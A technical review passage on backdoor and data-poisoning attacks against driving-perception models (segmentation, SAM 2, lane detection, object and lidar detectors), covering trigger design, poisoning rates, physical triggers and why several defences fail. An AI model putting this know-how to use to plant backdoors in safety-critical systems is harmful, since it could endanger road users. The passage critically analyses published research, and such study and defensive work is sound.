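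The models were weak by current standards, with a mIoU of 30 to 47 on Cityscapes. The comparison has no scores for unpoisoned models, so it doesn't show how much the attack lowers accuracy on clean images. In Brosch and Maag's tests, which used stronger models and cars as the attacked class, *ConSeg* reached 86.2% on DeepLabV3+ and 89.2% on SegFormer. It was less effective than the influencer attack on DeepLabV3+ but far more effective on SegFormer.

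The attack also worked when the motorbike used as the trigger, or its surroundings, changed. In training, the motorbike always stood on unlabeled areas, but at test time the ASR was between 89% and 96% when it stood on roads, sidewalks, plants or buildings. Motorbikes cut from other images, including some from BDD100K, worked as well as the original.

If any motorbike activates the backdoor, the real motorbikes in clean Cityscapes images should also make riders disappear, and a developer might notice this in the score for riders. If real motorbikes don't activate it, the model may have learned to recognise the edges of a pasted object, and the attack would be less useful on a road. All the motorbikes in the tests were pasted, so the experiments don't show which is true.

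*ConSeg* makes the poisoned images less conspicuous. Three commercial chatbots flagged 60% to 100% of the influencer attack's training samples as suspicious, but none of *ConSeg*'s. The samples still contain false annotations, and *ConSeg* suggests that developers compare masks with images to find them.

### How far a trigger could reach in Mask R-CNN

Nobody appears to have tested an influencer attack on Mask R-CNN, so the following is inferred from its design. Because the heads process each proposal separately, a trigger on the road can affect the prediction for a car elsewhere only if the backbone has already mixed information about the trigger into the car's features.

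The layer sizes limit how far a trigger can be from a grid cell and still influence it. Each cell of the 16-pixel grid depends on a patch of the image that is 291 pixels wide with the 50-layer backbone and 835 pixels wide with the 101-layer backbone. The feature pyramid mixes in a coarser stage, which widens the patches to 483 and 1,027 pixels. The limit is therefore about 145 to 510 pixels from the cell's centre, depending on the backbone and whether the model uses the feature pyramid.

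Lan and colleagues measured distances in images at half the original size, so their furthest band, 120 to 150 pixels, equals 240 to 300 pixels in a full-size Cityscapes image. The smaller backbone would mostly miss a trigger at that distance, even with a feature pyramid, while the larger one could detect it. The practical range is probably shorter, because the value of each cell in the feature map depends mainly on the middle of its image patch.

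Mask R-CNN also lacks the parts that spread context most widely in segmentation models. Brosch and Maag found that in a backdoored DeepLabV3+, a car that the final output labels as road can often still be detected in the features just before the atrous convolutions. This suggests that much of the backdoor's effect arises in the later layers, which have no counterpart in Mask R-CNN. It is only weak evidence about Mask R-CNN, because the backbone might learn to transmit the trigger's effect if no other part of the model could.

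The attack would largely fail if the trigger's signal did not reach the car's features. If the attacker deleted all car annotations in the 5% of training images that had a trigger on the road, such a model would minimize its training loss by lowering its "car" probability to about 95% for every car, and hardly any cars would disappear. The weaker results of BadDet's global attack on Faster R-CNN fit this reasoning.

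A trigger right next to a car is much more likely to work than a distant one. Proposals often extend somewhat beyond the object, so the heads may receive the trigger's features along with the car's. The whole car would usually vanish, whereas in semantic segmentation the attack could leave a gap in the car's mask labelled as road. To produce such a gap in instance segmentation, the attacker could leave the class and box correct and erase part of the annotated mask in triggered images. The mask head would then have to detect the trigger from the limited features inside the proposal.

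Distance should limit transformer-based instance-segmentation models less, as the success of *DETOUR*'s global attack on DETR suggests.

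## Attacks on single objects and on promptable segmenters

The fine-grained and influencer attacks on semantic segmentation relabel every object of a class at once. *Poisoning the Pixels*, published in March 2026, presents a method called BADSEG and adds attacks that make a model label empty road as cars, label a sidewalk as road, or relabel only the car that carries the trigger.

### Four changes to a street scene

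BADSEG divides classes into objects, such as cars and people, and background, such as roads, sidewalks and vegetation. The team tested one example of each combination: car to person, car to road, road to car and sidewalk to road.

The paper describes a driving system whose developer trains a segmentation model on public datasets. Planning software uses the model's output to find obstacles and drivable surfaces. The vehicle might brake unnecessarily if the model labels road as a car, or steer onto a sidewalk that the model labels as road. The attacker supplies part of the training data, with altered images and annotations, but doesn't control the training or know the details of the victim's model.

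The attacks ran on BDD100K. Each cell gives the pixel-level ASR and, in brackets, the mIoU on clean images, both in percent.

| Attack | ConvNeXt-T | PSPNet | DeepLabV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | – (63.2) | – (58.9) | – (60.6) |
| Car to person | 93.5 (62.7) | 90.9 (50.5) | 93.7 (57.4) |
| Car to road | 94.3 (63.1) | 93.3 (57.8) | 91.0 (57.9) |
| Road to car | 98.4 (62.6) | 97.8 (49.8) | 95.9 (58.7) |
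| Sidewalk to road | 93.2 (62.8) | 93.2 (49.1) | 90.5 (57.4) |

The poisoned ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network that the team used for most of its other tests, had clean scores comparable to those of unpoisoned models. PSPNet's clean score fell by 8 to 10 points in three of the four attacks, though the team considers its scores comparable too. A developer who knew PSPNet's normal score would probably investigate a drop that large.

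The ConvNeXt-T results match those the paper lists elsewhere for a poisoning rate of 20%. At 5%, the four attacks still reached 88% to 93%. BDD100K has pixel annotations for 10,000 images, so even the lower rate means altering hundreds of them. The paper also names Cityscapes as a benchmark but gives Cityscapes scores only for unpoisoned models.

On ConvNeXt-T, BADSEG's car-to-road attack did better than the BADSEG team's own versions of three older attacks. The influencer attack reached 83.1%, the object-free attack 78.6% and the fine-grained attack, with its black line, only 18.2%. Li and colleagues originally measured 78% to 83% for the fine-grained attack with the black line, on other models and another dataset, so the comparison may be unfair to it.

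Three transformer models were about as vulnerable as the convolutional ones, with success rates of 90% to 98% in the same four attacks.

### Searching for a trigger on a surrogate model

An attacker who cannot access the victim's model can train a similar one, called a surrogate, and look for a trigger that works well on it. BADSEG describes a trigger by its shape, size, position, number of copies and opacity, with a short list of options for each. It then looks for the combination that minimises

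Σ L(S(T(x, δ)), y′)

where S is the surrogate, T(x, δ) is the image x with trigger δ, and y′ is the false annotation.

Training algorithms change numbers in small steps, but there are no small steps between a circle and a square. BADSEG therefore gives each option a probability ξ and uses a weighted mixture of all options during the search. The weight of option i is

w_i = exp((log ξ_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log ξ_j + g_j)/τ)

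Here g_i is random noise that makes the search try different options, and τ is a "temperature" that falls over time. If two sizes have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their weights without noise are 0.6 and 0.4 at τ = 1, but 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. The mixture gradually becomes a single choice, and the attacker finally keeps the most probable option.

The search seems to contribute little to the results. Varying the trigger's shape or size changed the success rate by only about three points, and some options the search had rejected did slightly better. For the car-to-person attack, the search chose a triangle at 60% opacity, but the main result is identical to the one listed for a circle at 40%. The paper's claim that the optimised settings consistently perform best does not fit its own numbers.

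The number of triggers mattered much more for the sidewalk attack. One trigger caused 49% of the sidewalk pixels to be classified as road, and five caused 93%, probably because a sidewalk can stretch across the whole image. Moving the trigger off the car clearly weakened the car-to-road attack, but when the target class was "person", it reduced the attack's success by only three points. The paper does not explain why.

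The attacker also uses the surrogate to choose classes. BADSEG averages the surrogate's features for each class and favors pairs with close averages, on the theory that similar classes are easier to swap. Cars and road are the second-closest pair on ConvNeXt-T, but the choice of target class made little difference. The attacked model classified 92.5% of car pixels as sky, and the rate was between 90.6% and 94.3% for all 11 background classes.

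The success rate depended far more on the attacked class. With road as the target, it was 94% for cars, 80% for bicycles, 75% for people, 41% for riders and motorcycles, and 1% for trains. The team attributes the result for trains to their rarity in the dataset. Rarity may also explain much of the difference among the other classes, since cars are by far the most common of these objects in street scenes. *BadDet* had a similar problem with its attack to make sheep disappear.

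### One car, or only a red one

In BADSEG's instance-level attack, the attacker puts the trigger on one car and relabels only that car's pixels as "road" or "person". Other cars in the image keep their correct class. The model therefore has to learn to misclassify only the car with the trigger, even though semantic segmentation does not separate one car from another. To prepare these annotations, the attacker has to know which pixels belong to which car.

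When only one car had a trigger, ConvNeXt-T labelled 90.8% of that car's pixels as road in one version of the attack and 89.3% as a person in the other. These rates are only about four percentage points lower than when every car had a trigger.

The evidence that the other cars stay intact is less direct. The paper reports an mIoU for triggered images that excludes the attacked pixels. In the road version it was 64.2, compared with 64.6 on clean images, which rules out a large effect on the rest of the scene. But "car" is only one of 19 classes, so if a tenth of the other cars' pixels had also become road, the mean would have fallen by only about half a point. A separate score for the cars without a trigger would have been more informative.

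The conditional attack requires both a trigger and a second property, which the team chose to be the color red. Red cars without the trigger and blue cars with it should keep their class. Someone who found the trigger and tested it on a few cars might conclude that it was harmless.

When red cars with the trigger made up 1% of the poisoned samples, the model labelled 89.7% of the attacked pixels as road. At 25%, the figure was 92.0%. Both results cover only red cars with the trigger. The paper shows example images but gives no success rate for triggered cars in other colours. The attack might work on those cars too. Unless the training data also contain correctly annotated triggered cars in other colours, the trigger alone predicts the false class, so the model can fit the data without learning the colour condition.

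To use these attacks on a road, the attacker would print the trigger and stick it on the back of a parked car, or on the ground for the attacks on roads and sidewalks. The team described this scenario but did not test it with real objects.

### How well BADSEG stays hidden

The team argues that its poisoned images are hard to distinguish from clean ones because the average pixel difference between them is small. That average depends heavily on how much of the image the triggers cover. The reported mean squared error for the instance-level attack is about one-fifteenth of that for the ordinary car-to-road attack, which is consistent with placing a trigger on one car instead of all of them. A small average does not show that a person would overlook the trigger. The measure also excludes the annotations, where a reviewer could see a car labeled as road.

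The team tried six defences that other researchers had developed mainly for image classifiers:

- Ten epochs of fine-tuning helped most. With clean data equal to 10% of the training set, the success rate of the car-to-road attack fell from 94% to 53%. With 1%, it fell only to 91%.
- Pruning, which switches off the least active channels in the last layer, had almost no effect.
- Anti-backdoor learning (ABL) looks for samples with unusual training losses and retrains without them. BADSEG's attacks still succeeded on 78% to 91% of the pixels, and mIoU on clean images fell to between 52 and 59.
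- STRIP, TeCo and Beatrix try to recognise triggered images. Most of their ROC-AUC scores were close to 0.5, the value for guessing, and the best was 0.66.

The adapted version of STRIP averages its evidence over all the pixels in an image, and the adapted versions of TeCo and Beatrix are simplified in similar ways. Such averaging can easily hide a change to one car. The results therefore show that simple adaptations fail, but detectors built to examine separate regions might do better.

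### Segmenters that need a prompt

Unlike Mask R-CNN, which finds objects by itself, a promptable segmenter takes an image and a prompt and outlines only the object the prompt indicates. The prompt can be a point on the object, a box around it or an existing mask. *Attack-SAM* (2023) notes that the returned mask has no class label. If a user clicks on a van, the Segment Anything Model (SAM) returns its outline without identifying it as a van.

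SAM has three main parts. An image encoder f converts the image x into features, a prompt encoder h does the same for the prompt r, and a mask decoder g combines them:

mask = g(f(x), h(r))

SAM 2 extends promptable segmentation to video. The user marks an object in the first frame, and the model tracks it through later frames using a memory of earlier ones.

SAM's masks have no class labels, so a backdoor has to alter the mask itself. The version of BADSEG for SAM has three forms. Mask distortion changes the mask's shape, position or extent, mask erasure leaves it empty, and mask injection adds a mask where there is no object. As before, the attacker optimises the trigger on a surrogate model and falsifies the masks in the training data.

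On a small version of SAM 2, distortion reached an ASR of 0.9134, erasure 0.9082 and injection 0.9166. These results are weak evidence about driving, because the test images show chemistry experiments with transparent vessels. They are also hard to interpret, because the paper defines the ASR as the share of pixels that receive a target class, but SAM does not output classes. The paper also does not explain how it counts a successful distortion, report clean scores for the backdoored SAM model, or identify the prompts used.

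*A Comprehensive Survey on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* described BadSAM, a backdoor attack on SAM, in 2023. *Poisoning the Pixels* later still presented SAM as unexplored in backdoor research. *Attack-SAM*, also from 2023, removed SAM's masks with adversarial examples instead of a backdoor.

### BadVSFM and the failure of plain poisoning

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models*, first tried ordinary data poisoning on SAM 2. They added a trigger to 5% of the training frames, replaced the correct masks with empty ones and fine-tuned the model. The attack barely worked with any of the four triggers. On DAVIS, a set of short everyday videos, its success rate was at most 4.0% with point prompts and zero with box or mask prompts. With point prompts, an unpoisoned model returned empty masks in 2.1% of frames.

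BadVSFM goes beyond data poisoning because the attacker must control the training. The attacker takes a public SAM 2 model, fine-tunes it with special loss functions and publishes the weights, for example on Hugging Face.

The training has two stages. The first changes only the image encoder, using the loss

L₁ = mean over triggered frames of ‖f(x) − f′(x_target)‖² + mean over clean frames of ‖f(x) − f′(x)‖²

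where f′ is the encoder of a clean reference model. The first term pulls the features of every triggered frame towards those of one image that the attacker has chosen. The second keeps the features of clean frames where they were. In the next stage, the attacker trains only the decoder. It learns to output the false mask for triggered frames, whatever the prompt, and to copy the reference model on clean frames.

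The first stage alone planted the backdoor, with a 94.4% success rate for point prompts, but it reduced accuracy on clean videos. The second stage alone reached 3.9%, evidently because the decoder cannot respond to a trigger if the encoder's features barely change when the trigger is present.

The gradients point to the same problem. A sample's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would shift the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues compared the encoder's gradients for clean and triggered versions of the same frames, using cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The average was 0.29 for plain poisoning and −0.21 for BadVSFM. So plain poisoning tended to update the encoder in similar directions for both versions, while BadVSFM tended to update it in opposing directions.

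Prompts may also make plain poisoning harder. In every clean example, the prompt marks a real object and the correct output is that object's mask, so training strongly favors following the prompt. However, the plain attacks were tested only at a poisoning rate of 5% with five epochs of fine-tuning, and a higher rate or longer training might have given a different result.

BADSEG's success on SAM 2 is hard to reconcile with this failure, since BADSEG also appears to rely on falsified training masks. The two experiments used different versions of SAM 2, and one tested still images while the other tested video. They may also have measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues count a mask as missing only if every pixel is empty, so a mask reduced to a few stray pixels counts as a failed attack. Until someone runs both methods under the same conditions, it is unclear whether poisoned data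 alone can reliably plant a backdoor in SAM 2.

### Missing and deformed masks

BadVSFM can make a mask disappear or replace it with a circle in the middle of the frame. The table shows results on DAVIS, where the trigger is a small square in the corner of the frame. For missing masks, the numbers are the percentage of frames with an empty mask. For the circle, they are the average IoU between the model's mask and the circle, multiplied by 100.

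| Training and target | Point prompt | Box prompt | Mask prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned, missing mask | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain poisoning, missing mask | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| BadVSFM, missing mask | 93.0 | 92.2 | 48.3 |
| BadVSFM, circle | 42.0 | 38.0 | 14.7 |

The two measures are not comparable, so the table does not show that missing masks are twice as easy to produce as circles. Some of the overlap with the circle may not come from the backdoor, because an ordinary mask of an object in the middle of the frame would also overlap the circle. The paper gives no figure for an unpoisoned model.

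Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between prompts to how much information each gives about the object. A point marks only one position on the object, a box gives its approximate extent, and a mask gives its exact outline in the first frame. The more information a prompt gives, the harder it is for the trigger to override.

Against attacks that erase masks, however, box prompts gave almost no more protection than point prompts. With one of the fainter triggers, boxes lowered the success rate from 64.9% to 52.2%, but with another the rate was slightly higher for boxes than for points. On SAM 2, only mask prompts consistently resisted the attack, and they protected less as the poisoning rate rose. At a poisoning rate of 15%, the attack erased 74.3% of the masks even with mask prompts. On BioSAM2, a medical version of the model, one trigger reached a success rate of 88.6% with mask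 prompts.

The backdoor also reduced performance on clean DAVIS videos. With box prompts, mIoU fell from 0.902 to 0.852, and a combined score for overlap and contour accuracy fell from 0.729 to 0.586, so the outlines lost more accuracy than the areas. On LVOS, a set of longer videos, the backdoored model scored higher than the clean one with box prompts (0.875 against 0.607), which suggests these scores depend heavily on the training run.

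Zhang and colleagues also tested a digitally inserted leaf, traffic cone or baseball as the trigger, with success rates of 91% to 94% for point prompts. In separate tests with the square trigger, covering three quarters of it lowered the success rate from 92% to 68%, and halving its size lowered the rate to 76%.

None of the five defences tested against BadVSFM had much effect. After fine-tuning on clean data equal to 10% of the original dataset, the attack's success rate rose slightly for point and box prompts, to about 98%. The same amount of clean data had roughly halved the success of several BADSEG attacks. BadVSFM may be more persistent because its attacker deliberately separates the features of clean and triggered frames, but the models and measures differ too much to be sure.

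### How this compares with Mask R-CNN

Three of BADSEG's four changes have a counterpart among attacks on Mask R-CNN. Turning a car into a person corresponds to a misclassification attack, turning a car into road corresponds to a disappearance attack, and turning road into a car corresponds to a generation attack. The fourth, the sidewalk attack, has no counterpart because Mask R-CNN does not segment surfaces.

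BADSEG's success rates do not translate directly to instance segmentation, because they are measured in pixels. If 91% of a car's pixels are classified as road, a fragment of the car remains in the segmented image. Mask R-CNN first has to detect whether a car is present. To add a nonexistent car, an attack must make Mask R-CNN produce a high class score, a box and a plausible outline, but it only has to make a semantic-segmentation model classify an area as "car".

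Attacking a single object should be easier in Mask R-CNN, which classifies each proposal separately. *BadDet* had already attacked single objects in Faster R-CNN in 2022. The conditional attack might also work on Mask R-CNN, since the car's colour and the trigger both lie inside the proposal, so the class head could learn to combine them. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Mask R-CNN's mask head resembles a segmenter with a box prompt, because it outlines the object inside a predicted box. BadVSFM's results show that even a correct box does not guarantee a mask. But BadVSFM shifts the features of the entire frame. Mask R-CNN's class and box heads also use those features, so the boxes would probably disappear along with the masks. Mask R-CNN also could not draw a circle in the middle of the image for a car at the edge, because a mask cannot extend beyond its box.

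Mask R-CNN may still be vulnerable to plain poisoning, even though it failed on SAM 2. Unlike SAM 2, Mask R-CNN receives no prompt marking an object's location, and in *BadDet*'s tests, poisoned data alone made Faster R-CNN miss most of the people marked with the trigger.

If a self-driving car did use a promptable segmenter, another model, such as a detector that outputs boxes, would have to supply the prompts. A trigger that erased the mask would leave the detector's box in place, and the system could treat a box without a mask as an obstacle or a fault. In Mask R-CNN, an attack that removes a car's box also removes its mask, so the system has no such mismatch to detect.

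A backdoored promptable segmenter could also harm Mask R-CNN indirectly if annotators used the segmenter to draw masks for Mask R-CNN's training data. Whenever the trigger appeared in a street image, the segmenter would produce a false mask, and Mask R-CNN could learn to associate the trigger with the error. An annotator would notice an empty mask after clicking on a car, but might accept one that was slightly too small. None of these papers tested this attack.

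## Physical triggers and their effect on driving

Most of the success rates so far come from triggers pasted into image files. On a road, a camera has to capture the trigger, which looks different in every frame. For the camera in the earlier distance example, a trigger 50 cm high is 50 pixels high at 10 m and 10 pixels high at 50 m. Motion blur is worst at close range. At 50 km/h, with an exposure of a hundredth of a second, an object 3 m to the side of the car's path blurs across about four pixels at 10 m but less than one at 30 m. The trigger may also be turned away from the camera, in shade or wet.

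Tests with a Post-it on a stop sign, a basketball, a T-shirt with a bear on it and a printed sheet on the road have shown that real objects can activate a backdoor. None of these tests included a vehicle acting on the model's output.

### Traffic cones and lane detection

*Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested an attack on moving vehicles. The attack targets lane detection, which finds lane boundaries and produces no object masks, so the results are only indirect evidence about Mask R-CNN.

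The trigger is a pair of traffic cones near a lane boundary, one standing and one fallen. The researchers added the cones to training images digitally and used real ones in the vehicle tests. In one version, they redrew the lane boundary in the annotation so that it led into the neighbouring lane. In the other, they left the annotations correct and used the same image-resizing trick as MACAB. For example, the full-size image and its annotation might show a right-hand bend, while the resized image shows a left-hand bend with cones.

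Han and colleagues measured success by the angle between the directions of the true and predicted lanes. They tested four models on TuSimple, a lane dataset with 3,626 training images, using 50 images without the cones and the same 50 with them. The table shows average angles in degrees, and its last column gives the result for left-hand bends, then for right-hand bends.

| Model | No cones, backdoored | Cones, unpoisoned | Cones, 20 false annotations | Cones, 100 false annotations | Cones, correct annotations |
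|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.8 | 1.2 | 22.3 | 24.6 | 26.8 / 34.9 |
| LaneATT | 0.6 | 0.9 | 24.6 | 25.4 | 21.3 / 22.4 |
| UltraFast | 0.5 | 0.8 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 30.3 / 23.3 |
| PolyLaneNet | 2.7 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 21.5 / 21.3 |

Twenty poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set, had nearly as much effect as 100. The cones hardly affected the unpoisoned models. Poisoning reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly. With 100 false annotations, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 95.5% for UltraFast and from 89.8% to 87.8% for PolyLaneNet, which had the largest drop of the three models with a listed unpoisoned score.

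The four models work in different ways. For example, SCNN decides whether each pixel belongs to a lane boundary, while LaneATT starts from anchors, much as Faster R-CNN does. Han and colleagues conclude that an attacker does not need to know which kind of model the victim will train. This is convincing for the attack with false annotations, but the attack with correct annotations depends on the resizing method. They suggest that the attacker could add poisoned images for each common method, but the attacker would also have to guess the input size, which differs between all four models.

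The team appears to have measured these angles in the image, so they are not steering angles. For the same example camera, with an image 720 pixels high, an error of 24 degrees would move the end of a straight lane about 4 m sideways at a distance of 30 m, which is roughly the width of a lane.

The paper's introduction claims a success rate of about 96%, but none of its reported results gives that figure. An appendix reports a conventional attack success rate, which is very low for every model. It argues that this measure is unsuitable because it counts all lane boundaries, while the attack shifts only those of the vehicle's own lane. The objection is reasonable, but an average angle cannot show how often the attack works. An average of 24 degrees could mean an error of 24 degrees in every image, or of 48 degrees in half of them and none in the rest.

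The team ran the physical tests with an unmanned ground vehicle and a Baidu Apollo development vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. With the cones in place, the ground vehicle identified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees. This shows that a backdoor can make a real vehicle leave its path. The paper documents these tests with pictures and videos, but doesn't give speeds, the number of runs or the share that failed. It also shows that the trigger was detected at several distances, but doesn't give a success rate for each. A simulator test could have provided such numbers, but the team did not run one.

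Cones could also activate the backdoor by accident. Han and colleagues searched common traffic datasets and did not find their trigger arrangement, but a fallen cone next to a standing one is plausible at any roadworks. They report no results for other arrangements of cones, so it is unclear how specific the trigger is.

### A T-shirt in rain, shade and at an angle

Tests on object detectors provide more evidence about distance and viewing angle. In *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022), the group that later developed MACAB used natural objects as triggers to hide people from detectors. Qian, Ji and colleagues could not compare the attack in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) with this earlier attack on COCO, because the group had used its own videos and extra training images.

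Qian and colleagues trained YOLOv5 to miss people who wear a printed picture of a face. They assume the attacker controls the training and publishes the finished model. Unlike ordinary poisoning, their attack scales the trigger to the size of each person, to mimic the effect of distance, and then trains the model on triggers covered with the noise that best hides them.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded on 86% of people in COCO images when the trigger was scaled, compared with 31% to 50% when it had one fixed size. A BadDet-style attack succeeded on only 20%. *BadDet* had reported a 57% success rate for disappearance attacks on YOLOv3, so the test probably favoured models that had seen scaled triggers in training.

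On clean images, the scaled trigger lowered average precision for people from 75.0 to 74.1 and mAP from 56.5 to 54.9. The effect of the noise training on clean images is less certain, because the paper lists identical clean scores and success rates with and without it, while another table gives the two models different success rates.

The team rendered people in a 3D scene to vary one condition at a time. The table shows the percentage of people that each model missed. The baseline is a backdoored model trained without the full method.

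| Condition | Baseline backdoor | With noise training |
|---|---|---|
| Distance 2 m | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Distance 7 m | 16.7 | 83.3 |
| Distance 12 m | 12.5 | 79.2 |
| Facing the camera | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Turned by 30 degrees | 20.8 | 75.0 |
| Turned by 60 degrees | 4.2 | 29.2 |
| Dim light | 4.2 | 87.5 |
| Medium light | 79.2 | 95.8 |
| Bright light | 8.3 | 58.3 |

Each percentage is a multiple of 1/24, so there were probably only 24 images per condition. Small differences therefore mean little, but the large ones are clear. The baseline worked at 2 m, face on and in medium light, and failed almost everywhere else. The stronger attack still worked at 12 m but mostly failed when the person was turned 60 degrees. A pedestrian crossing the road is usually side-on to an approaching car, so a picture on the chest would be a poor trigger in that situation.

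Motion blur also limited the stronger attack. On COCO images with simulated blur, its success rate was still 81% at a moderate setting but fell to 34% and then 15% at the two heaviest. Simulated rain had much less effect, and the success rate was 76% at the highest setting.

To test the attack physically, Qian and colleagues used a smartphone to film people wearing the T-shirt. The experiment involved no driving. The model missed the people in 41% to 69% of cases in a corridor, 36% to 63% on a sunny rooftop and 61% to 78% on a rooftop in rain. The average over the nine videos was about 60%, compared with 8% for the baseline backdoor and 2% for a clean model. Rain is unlikely to help the attack, so the higher rates in rain probably reflect differences in how the people moved or stood. The team found that the attack generally succeeded more often at short distances and narrow angles, but gave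 no figures for either in these videos.

### A mug from several sides

*DETOUR* measures how a detector's response depends on the trigger's size. A DETR model trained with a 50-pixel trigger in the corner of the image misclassified objects in 87% of cases when tested with a trigger of that size, about 70% with a 100-pixel trigger, and under 10% with a 10-pixel one. If a real trigger measured 50 pixels at 10 m, it would measure 100 pixels at 5 m and 10 pixels at 50 m. The backdoor would therefore respond late, when the car was already close. Small triggers also failed in the segmentation tests on street scenes.

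DETOUR pasted photographs of a mug, taken from several sides, into COCO images at varying sizes and positions to make the backdoor less dependent on size, position and viewpoint. It then moved a 50-pixel mug across the test images in steps of 50 pixels, with a randomly chosen view at each position. Averaged over all positions, the attack that turns objects into people succeeded in 83% of cases. Two disappearance attacks reached 91% and 99%, and two generation attacks reached 97% and nearly 100%. With a 70-pixel mug, the averages were one to eight percentage points lower.

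Clean mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 was 72.2 for the unpoisoned model and between 70.0 and 72.2 for five of the six attacks. It fell to 64.4 for the attack that generates objects of random classes, a drop that a developer would probably notice.

The paper calls the attack practical, but its measured tests use pasted photographs, which leave out blur, shadows and reflections. It doesn't report success by viewing angle or state whether the test views differed from those in training. Its misclassification formula counts an image as a success if a single object receives the false class. The attacker controls the training and poisons 30% or 70% of the images, depending on the attack.

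A mug would also be too small to work as a trigger in traffic. A mug 10 cm high measures 50 pixels only at a distance of 2 m, and an object would have to be 1.5 m high to measure 50 pixels at 30 m. *DETOUR* argues that any real object could replace the mug, but its results do not show whether larger objects, such as a wheelie bin, work as well.

A backdoor in Mask R-CNN might be less sensitive to changes in trigger size than one in these detectors, which would help the attacker, but no one seems to have tested this. Mask R-CNN converts the features of every proposal to a grid of fixed size, so a sticker that covers a fifth of a car's width covers about a fifth of the grid's width at any distance, as long as the camera still resolves it.

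### From a missed frame to late braking

A self-driving car brakes and steers based on a series of images. Its tracker predicts where each known object should be in the next frame and keeps tracking an object for a while if the detector misses it. None of these object-detection experiments included a tracker or a planner, so the following numbers are only illustrations. They assume ten images a second and a speed of 50 km/h.

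One missed frame lasts a tenth of a second, and the car travels 1.4 m in that time. If the tracker is already tracking the object, it fills in the missing detection, and the miss does not affect the planner. A false object that appears in a single frame is also harmless if the tracker requires detections in more than one frame to confirm an object.

The effect of a persistent miss depends on when the trigger comes into view. If the car was already tracking a pedestrian, the tracker keeps the track until its time limit runs out. If the trigger is visible from the start, the track may never begin. Suppose the tracker reports an object only after three detections in a row. A detector that misses 2% of frames needs just over three frames on average. One that misses 60%, the average in the T-shirt videos, needs about 24 if misses are independent, and the car travels 34 m in that time. If the pedestrian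 was 40 m ahead, only 6 m would remain, and hard braking from 50 km/h takes about 14 m.

An attack that fails in 40% of frames can still cause a collision. In practice, misses cluster because neighbouring frames show the trigger at a similar distance and angle, so the tracker would find some people almost immediately and others not at all. A tracker that confirms a person after detections in any three of the last ten frames would be much harder to fool than one that needs three in a row.

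A tracker can catch a wrong size if the error begins suddenly. In the earlier example, shrinking a car's box by a fifth raised its estimated distance from 15 m to 18.75 m. If that happened between two frames, the car would seem to jump away at 135 km/h relative to the camera, and the tracker could reject the measurement as implausible. If the trigger were in view from the beginning, every box would be too small by the same share, so there would be no jump to reject and the planner would brake late.

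Lane errors affect steering more directly, since a lane-keeping system follows the detected boundaries. The system can compare those boundaries with earlier frames or a stored map, but Han and colleagues' ground vehicle drove into the trees despite any checks its software made.

### Poisoning the lidar as well

Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, would still detect a car hidden from the camera if the attacker has poisoned only the camera's model. However, lidar detectors also learn from annotated data. In *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022) trained a lidar detector to miss any car with a certain object on its roof.

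The attacker supplies part of the training data and knows the design of the victim's model, but does not control its training. In the basic version, the attacker adds the trigger object's laser points to some cars and deletes those cars' boxes. In a stealthier version, every real car keeps its correct box, and the attacker adds clusters of points that the model would classify as cars but a person would not. The attacker attaches the trigger to these clusters and gives them no boxes, so the model learns to associate the trigger with background, as happens with the noise patches in *Attacking by Aligning*. In a survey, 50 people recognised the fake cars in only 13.5% of their responses.

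On KITTI, with a poisoning rate of 14% and a ball of 40 cm radius as the trigger, the basic version of the attack hid 92% of the cars from PIXOR, a lidar detector, and the stealthier version hid 75%. Recall on clean data fell by 7 percentage points in both cases, a noticeable loss, although the team describes clean performance as similar to an unpoisoned model's. The basic version also hid 83% of cars from PointPillars and 63% from VoxelNet.

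For the physical tests, Zhang and colleagues drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar towards a black saloon, closing the distance from 30 m to 5 m. The table shows the percentage of scans in which the backdoored detector missed the saloon.

| Object on the roof | Scans | Basic version | Stealthier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo bag | 187 | 96 | 94 |
| Cargo bag, saloon moving | 256 | 95 | 93 |
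| Exercise ball | 130 | 97 | 89 |
| Exercise ball, another car passing | 177 | 92 | 90 |
| Cardboard box, model trained on the bag | 194 | 76 | 68 |
| Suitcase, model trained on the bag | 191 | 76 | 65 |

These are the strongest physical results among the object-hiding attacks covered here, probably in part because lidar measures shape directly and depends little on daylight. All of them involve one target car within 30 m. The paper doesn't report how often an unpoisoned detector misses the saloon with the bag on its roof, so the backdoor may not have caused all of the misses.

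In the last two rows, a model trained to respond to a cargo bag also missed the vehicle in about three quarters of the scans with a suitcase or a box. Many families drive with luggage on the roof, so the backdoor could make the model miss cars whose drivers have nothing to do with the attack. These misses might also alert the developer to the backdoor.

Sensor fusion still protects against an attack on one sensor, but how well depends on how the system combines the results. If the system accepts an object that either sensor detects, an attacker has to defeat both to hide a car. With a camera attack that works in 60% of frames and an independent lidar attack that works in 96%, both sensors would miss the car in 58% of frames. If the system requires both sensors to agree, one backdoor is enough to hide a car, but the system rejects a false object that only the camera detects.

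Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a system with several sensors may detect the car they hid. They suggest a combined trigger, an object that changes the lidar points and carries a coloured sticker for the camera, but they did not test it. Some fusion systems train a single model on camera and lidar data together, using one set of annotations. Deleting a car's box from those annotations would affect what the model learns from both sensors, so the attacker might not need two separate backdoors.

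A backdoor changes the detector's output but not the laser measurements. The saloon still reflected the laser pulses in every scan. A separate rule could brake for any large group of points in the vehicle's path without classifying the object, so it would not depend on the poisoned model. The rule would help against a backdoor that hides cars or pedestrians, but not against one that creates a false lane, because the road surface in the next lane appears just as clear in the lidar data.

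## Finding and removing a backdoor from Mask R-CNN

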